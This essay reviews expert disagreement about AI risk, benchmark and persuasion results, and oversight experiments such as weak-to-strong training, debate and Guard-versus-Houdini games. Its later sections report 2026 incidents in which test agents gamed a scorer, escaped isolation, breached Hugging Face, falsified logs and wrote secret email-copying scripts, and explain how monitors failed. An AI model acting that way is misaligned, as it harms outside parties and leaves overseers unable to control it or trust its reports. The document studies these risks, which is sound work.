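Podcast guests are not typical researchers, so a survey of less famous ones is useful. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. He found two clusters of beliefs. People with the "controllable tool" outlook tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

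| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Others overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |
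| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Barely a third of respondents thought that people could always turn AI off, though someone can reject "always" without expecting to lose control. The belief that AGI is too distant to worry about was closely correlated with other beliefs in the survey. The two denials are logically separate, but many people seem to accept or reject both.

Field suspects that scepticism often comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its overseers, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. This supports his explanation only weakly, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms. Familiarity with instrumental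 convergence also accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether respondents thought the risk overstated (a correlation of −0.23), and respondents' opinions hardly changed when Field gave them a short passage about AI safety to read.

About 10 percent of the people he contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 9 percent of respondents worked on safety, most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so averages for that group are based on at most ten people. The survey shows that both outlooks exist among working researchers but can't establish how common each is.

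### Eight weeks of argument

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the disagreement, long discussion should bring the sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes an attempt to do this in spring 2023. Eleven AI experts who were worried about the technology spent eight weeks exchanging arguments with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. By the end, each group could summarise the other's case well.

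The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Almost none of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century. The sceptics' median probability that AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 was 90 percent, and the worried group's was 88 percent. If any catastrophe would have to come from such AI, the chance of one once it exists is about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the worried group.

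But AI that is better than people at most paid work might still fall well short of superintelligence. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

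The participants searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The worried group cared more about how alignment research turned out.

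The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its results don't show how widespread either view is. Its forecasts also date from 2023, when AI systems were far weaker. But the results suggest that people can understand each other's arguments well and still give them very different weight.

### Two questions for evidence

Most of these disagreements depend on two empirical questions. The first is how far and how fast AI capability will advance. Ng and the sceptical forecasters expect a long wait before AI far surpasses people, whereas Hinton and Wang expect a short one. Steady gains across many kinds of task would count against the sceptics, as would the disappearance of weaknesses they consider basic, such as LeCun's examples of driving and robotics. A lasting plateau in capability would support the sceptics' view.

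The second disputed claim is that control weakens as AI becomes more capable. LeCun expects safety measures to improve along with AI, and Yampolskiy expects them to fall behind. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can apply the same safeguard to weaker and stronger models and see whether it catches a smaller share of the stronger models' harmful actions. They can also check whether more capable models try harder to avoid being corrected or switched off, or are only better at it when they try.

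## What measured AI progress shows about superintelligence

Test scores bear on some reasons for denying superintelligence more than on others. Steep gains on unfamiliar tasks count against the view that progress has stalled. If AI systems caught up with the best people at a task and then stopped improving, that would support the view that people are already close to the limit. But no score can refute the claim that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because people have to assume a meaning to score the test. Good results also could not refute a proof that machines cannot have general intelligence, although they would leave its supporters with more and more to explain.

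### Unfamiliar games, hard mathematics and long tasks

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the latest of the tests that Chollet began. An AI system has to play games without instructions, working out the rules and goals by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities involved as exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.50 percent in March, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

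Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same test with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The lower score came from the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, so it is the right one for measuring progress. The higher score better shows what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

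FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43. But even if the errors had made 42 percent of the original problems impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent, so the errors cannot explain a score of 5. Epoch now considers the tier saturated, which means its scores can no longer be used to tell a very good system from a better one.

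METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so this measure can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

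Before the measure reached its limit, the horizon was doubling about every four months or faster. At four months per doubling, it would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 28 months. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a 50 percent success rate is low for real work. A project that required ten such tasks to all succeed would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

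Some sceptics had expected scores like these. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared benchmarks to false summits, where reaching one peak reveals a higher one behind it. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) brought together people who expect rapid progress and people who do not. They agreed that AI would probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028, but would still fail at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Because both sides predicted high benchmark scores, those scores are poor evidence for either view.

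The scores count against the prediction that AI would have leveled off by now. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are also hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that, outside mathematics and software, AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, because the test requires working out the rules of games that have no instructions.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are near the limit at many tasks is easier to test, because they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two of them, one of which was persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

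*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

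The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
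|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their opinions, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

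Speed seems to have been the deciding factor in these conversations, which undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it matters little outside games such as chess.

It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the prediction by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests of this kind, since people often give to charity willingly. Their prediction also stressed teams and simple automated tools, whereas the debaters wrote alone, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could paste in prepared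 answers to keep up with the AI.

The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal for a political campaign but less for controlling an AI, because someone who is talked into unlocking a door needs to be convinced only for a minute. But a trained guard would know to refuse, while the participants had no reason to resist.

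It is unclear how much further AI persuasion could improve. A common fear is that AI will tailor its messages to each person's psychology. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects.

### Forecasting

The other task in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was forecasting geopolitical events, where they expected trained teams in particular to keep up with AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and they earned more points for forecasts that were more accurate and stayed accurate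 for longer. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours on it.

The cup is a poor match for the prediction because the human entrants may not be the world's best and the questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such successes to "exhibition results".

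Metaculus ran a better test from January to April 2026. It compared the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of a team of leading bots on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Ranked as individuals, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

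So the prediction had narrowly held up in its best test. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim in July, based on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the figures for superforecasters came from a single round in 2024, in which the forecasters worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 figures become less reliable over time.

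Good Judgment's second objection was that AI systems might be copying the prediction-market prices that the benchmark shows them. An earlier model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was shown, and neither had the superforecasters' median forecast. A system can therefore match superforecasters on these questions without showing much judgement.

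Forecasters can be more accurate than market prices, however. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the November election. The superforecasters' average error score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101 (lower is better), and the superforecasters stayed ahead whichever way the undecided Alaska race went. Sixteen races is a small sample, and the comparison did not include an AI system.

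Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasters are close to the limit of possible accuracy. His study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football games and 6 percent on film receipts. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* that leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched, so sport is unusually hard to predict. He tried to estimate the limit for other events by assuming that AI would improve on people by as much as earlier advances had improved on what came before. For an event that was going to happen and that a market rated at 50 percent, his best possible AI would give a probability between 54 and 62 percent on average. He described the calculations as rough, but they suggest that AI could have a useful advantage even if the limit is only modestly above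 human accuracy.

Forecasting may also be unusual among tasks. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that AI will eventually become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting in particular". If that is right, a plateau in AI forecasting wouldn't necessarily support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider claim about human limits.

Predicting what would happen *if* someone took a particular action matters more for control, because an agent has to do this whenever it plans. In November 2026 experts still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters at this, though they had no up-to-date measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones.

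### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The evidence on an intelligence explosion comes mostly from AI companies, which now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its research in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though the company used its own models to rate this. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people at OpenAI still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

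AI can take over more of the work without making progress much faster. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, as one would expect if the slow steps limit the overall pace. Even if AI did its 26 percent of the work instantly, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed, and 99 percent to make it a hundred times as fast. This calculation leaves out experiments that people would never have had time to run without AI. The small speed-up so far is only weak evidence about later progress, because the possible gain grows quickly as AI takes over the last parts of the work.

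Those last parts may include judging which results are worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude agents two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the models were older than GPT-6 Astra. But the study tested this kind of judgment, which code counts and benchmark scores don't measure.

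Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research would bring proportionately more progress. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but a study of more than a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes over. The published figures fit this so far, although a rise in share from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is fast.

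Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much one generation of models speeds up work on the next, or of whether that speed-up is growing. The companies' figures mostly measure how much AI contributes to that work. If the contribution kept rising while models improved at the same rate, that would support Thorstad's view that good ideas get harder to find.

### When experts expect advanced AI, and what would count as superintelligence

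Forecasts differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, an AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a roughly 60 percent chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

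The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones, none of which is superintelligence. It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over a few years is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters will be about 2050.

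A better test of superintelligence would use new problems from many fields, including projects that take months, and would compare AI with the best human teams using good tools. It should also compare AI alone with AI alongside an expert. The expert now adds almost nothing in chess, but people may still add something in forecasting. Yann Riviere, who works for the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats its system like another professional who helps him improve his predictions.

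If experts in nearly every field could no longer improve an AI system's work, and usually made it worse when they changed it, that would be strong evidence of superintelligence. It would also answer Narayanan and Kapoor largely by their own standard, which compares AI with people who use AI. By then, though, the experts would have trouble judging the quality of the work, so the people running the test would need another way to grade it.

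## What experiments and incidents show about controlling more capable systems

Researchers can test whether control weakens as AI becomes more capable by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one and checking whether supervision gets worse as the gap between them grows. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a superintelligence. A different kind of evidence came in 2026, when AI agents from several companies got out of tests that their makers had meant to be sealed.

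### Weak teachers and strong students

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people worked on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chatbot. People with this help did much better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. The result is encouraging, but a chatbot that makes mistakes is easier to work with than a system far more capable than its users.

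Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, widened the gap by replacing the people with a small model. Their experiment, at OpenAI, had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. Then have it answer new questions, mistakes included.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

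They then calculated how much of the gap the student had recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the properly trained large model 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

| Task | Share recovered with plain training | Effect of the gap |
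|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half, for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Better with a larger student, worse with a smaller teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% at best, close to zero with the smallest teachers | Worse as the gap grows |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Poor even when the gap is small |

The student can overtake its teacher because it already knows a great deal from earlier training, and the teacher's answers mostly show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues got better results by also rewarding the student for staying confident in its own answers when the teacher disagreed. On the language tasks, with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. But it is a peculiar way of keeping control, because it trains the student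 to overrule its teacher, which helps only if the student is right and is trying to do what the teacher wants.

When students were much more capable than their teachers and received only plain training, they often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their teachers' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical account of this, in which the main limits are the teacher's quality and what the training rewards.

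Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This helped a lot in chess, a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences. The last result matters most here, because developers train chatbots on such predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that this way of training chatbots will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

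Even the good results may be too optimistic. The students had been trained on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people far better at these tasks than the small teachers, but nobody can give a superintelligence examples of superhuman work to train on. A superintelligence might also be so good at predicting what its human supervisors would say that it learns to repeat their mistakes. The experiment also gave the students no reason to deceive their teachers. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) examines whether stronger models exploit the limits of weaker supervisors.

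### Debate before a weaker judge

Researchers have also tested debates between two strong large language models (LLMs) before a weaker judge. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the result in their title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

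Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the evidence.

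The early experiments used one reading task, in which the debaters had seen a text that the judge had not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks involving mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend.

An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a low bar for comparison. Debaters can also show the relevant sentence to a judge who lacks the text, but a judge who cannot follow a proof may not recognise a flaw even when someone points to it. And if both debaters want the judge to believe something false, neither has a reason to expose it.

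*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a way to make persuasion matter less. The user accepts a model's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were 20 percent and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass all five of a series of five checks about once in 3,000 times. But the checks must be ones a person can carry out, and these are hard to find for a claim such as "this model will never turn against you".

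These oversight methods have also had little use outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes with the gap. One of the four authors is Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, usually a stronger model, which tries to get something past the Guard. Many models played both roles, and each received a separate rating for each role on the scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

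p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a deficit of 400 points it wins 9 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected three stages: a model too weak to play gains nothing from being slightly cleverer, then its play improves steadily, and finally it plays perfectly and can't improve. They found this pattern in a simple counting game. The final stage offers hope for control, because even a superintelligence cannot beat a competent child at noughts and crosses. If engineers could make oversight into that kind of game, greater intelligence would stop helping the Houdini.

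For the four games closer to real oversight, they assumed that players never reach the final stage.

| Game | Guard and Houdini | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers look for one secret killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two debaters | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
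| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a story | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is hardly better than the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

These percentages already account for a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model, in which every step has to succeed. Whether a chain helps depends on which side would win if Guard and Houdini had the same general ability. The following figures apply the formula to an overall gap of 400 points, assuming each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings.

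| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |

When the Guard has a large advantage, splitting the capability gap into smaller steps makes each contest easy enough to justify the risk of adding more contests. Without that advantage, each added step is another contest that the Guard will probably lose. So the plan of having each generation of AI supervise the next needs tasks that already favour the supervisor.

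The games are far from realistic. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to play villains, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. The results for Backdoor Code are also less alarming than they look. Smarter Houdinis did better because they more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked, but the Guard was no more likely to miss their working flaws than those of weaker Houdinis. This suggests that the smarter Houdinis were better at programming but not at deception.

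Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will let them estimate the chance that powerful AI escapes human control. They call this chance the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who according to an apocryphal story estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The games measure how often oversight fails, but the Compton constant also depends on what people can do afterwards. A Guard that loses one game loses control for good only if the loss leaves nobody able to respond.

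### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, on a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a safety organisation, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

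The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had misunderstood the scorer, which did not make the check they were trying to defeat, and that the attack did not improve their scores.

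The agents' behavior resembles instrumental convergence. Passwords and access to other computers were useful for almost any of their tasks, and they collected both for the group. But some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others, because self-preservation is only a means to a goal and giving it up sometimes served the goal better. An overseer who watched only for agents resisting shutdown would have missed the danger.

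The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company, then proceeded when another agent sent it a go-ahead. Some refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their message board while the attack was spreading soon joined.

Agents had been communicating this way during training since May, and one team at OpenAI noticed some of it late that month. In early July, the company's security staff rebuilt an affected system after an outage, accidentally erasing the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. The staff in charge did not know the agents had been cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

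The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. An alert on 19 July led it to the agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the tests. It could have stopped them at any time but, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, did not know that it should.

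### Two readings of the breach

Stuart Russell sees the breach as an early case of what the argument predicts. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said in November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. The agents were far from superintelligent, yet they cooperated in ways their makers had not planned and got past barriers that OpenAI had tested. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

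The other reading is that OpenAI had left most of its safeguards off. It ran the tests without many of the protections its customers get because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In later tests, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems they should have left alone. It also says that if its current monitoring of models' written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

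The second reading explains a great deal, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. OpenAI improved its monitor with hindsight, so the monitor's success on this incident does not show that it would catch the next one. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs very many agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If one agent in 50 would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 5,000, or six out of 30,000, and a single agent that finds a way out can tell the rest.

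OpenAI is also the only source for these claims. It limited the outside investigators mostly to studying how the agents behaved and reasoned, and did not let them assess how well its safeguards worked. It could remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators, who took no payment, say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without readers being told.

The investigators themselves relied on AI work that was hard to check. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and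 colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious trials, and the agents aimed to fool the scorer. Greenblatt, summarizing the *Brief independent investigation* (2026), says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That counts against the idea that the agents were plotting against their makers, but it helps overseers only a little, because overseers rely on the same records.

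### Breaches elsewhere, and the pauses

Within six months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents during tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says that human error left the tests without their intended isolation, and that his staff fixed the problem the same day. He denies that the models subverted any safeguards. He has an obvious interest in that account because it makes the problem easy to fix. He had published few technical details by then.

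If Lahav is right, these cases are weak evidence that AI can defeat its overseers, because the agents did not have to overcome strong safeguards. They are better evidence about the agents' goals, since a person who found the door of an exam room open would not normally break into the building opposite. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker likewise reports a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

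Training intended to make models safer can have side effects too. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person, Hindustan Times reports. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, tightened its security and paused some training of models it planned to release. In September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported another, broader pause. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

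These decisions support the view that people will keep control. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it and gave up revenue to avoid the risk. But the September incident happened after the company had strengthened its safeguards, so what it learned in July had not been enough. The pauses were also voluntary, and a rival might not make the same choice.

### AI that fixes other AI

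The most encouraging result came from Anthropic's research programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in other models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small model and used the score to choose its next attempt. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

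A method's score combined the shares of the possible improvement it achieved on three to five tests, and if it achieved no improvement on even one test, its total score was zero. The agents also had to preserve the model's general abilities, and the researchers held back a further test that the agents never saw.

The best-scoring methods improved on the untrained model in that hidden test for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

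Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The work is still progress. If AI can do this part of safety research cheaply, it becomes more plausible that safety will keep pace with capability.

But in the main experiments a leading model corrected much smaller ones, which is easier than supervising a superintelligence, where people would be the weaker side. Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored close to the released version on the ten faults, though the researchers caution that these scores do not measure its overall alignment.

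They chose faults that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research that no test can grade, such as judging whether the overall evidence shows that a new model is safe. It argues that even if the AIs doing this research are not scheming, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model.

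Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others concealed a forbidden step. The monitor that checked the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots, and nobody knows how much cheating it missed.

### The companies' own risk ratings

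Developers also rate the risks of the models they sell, often in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking.

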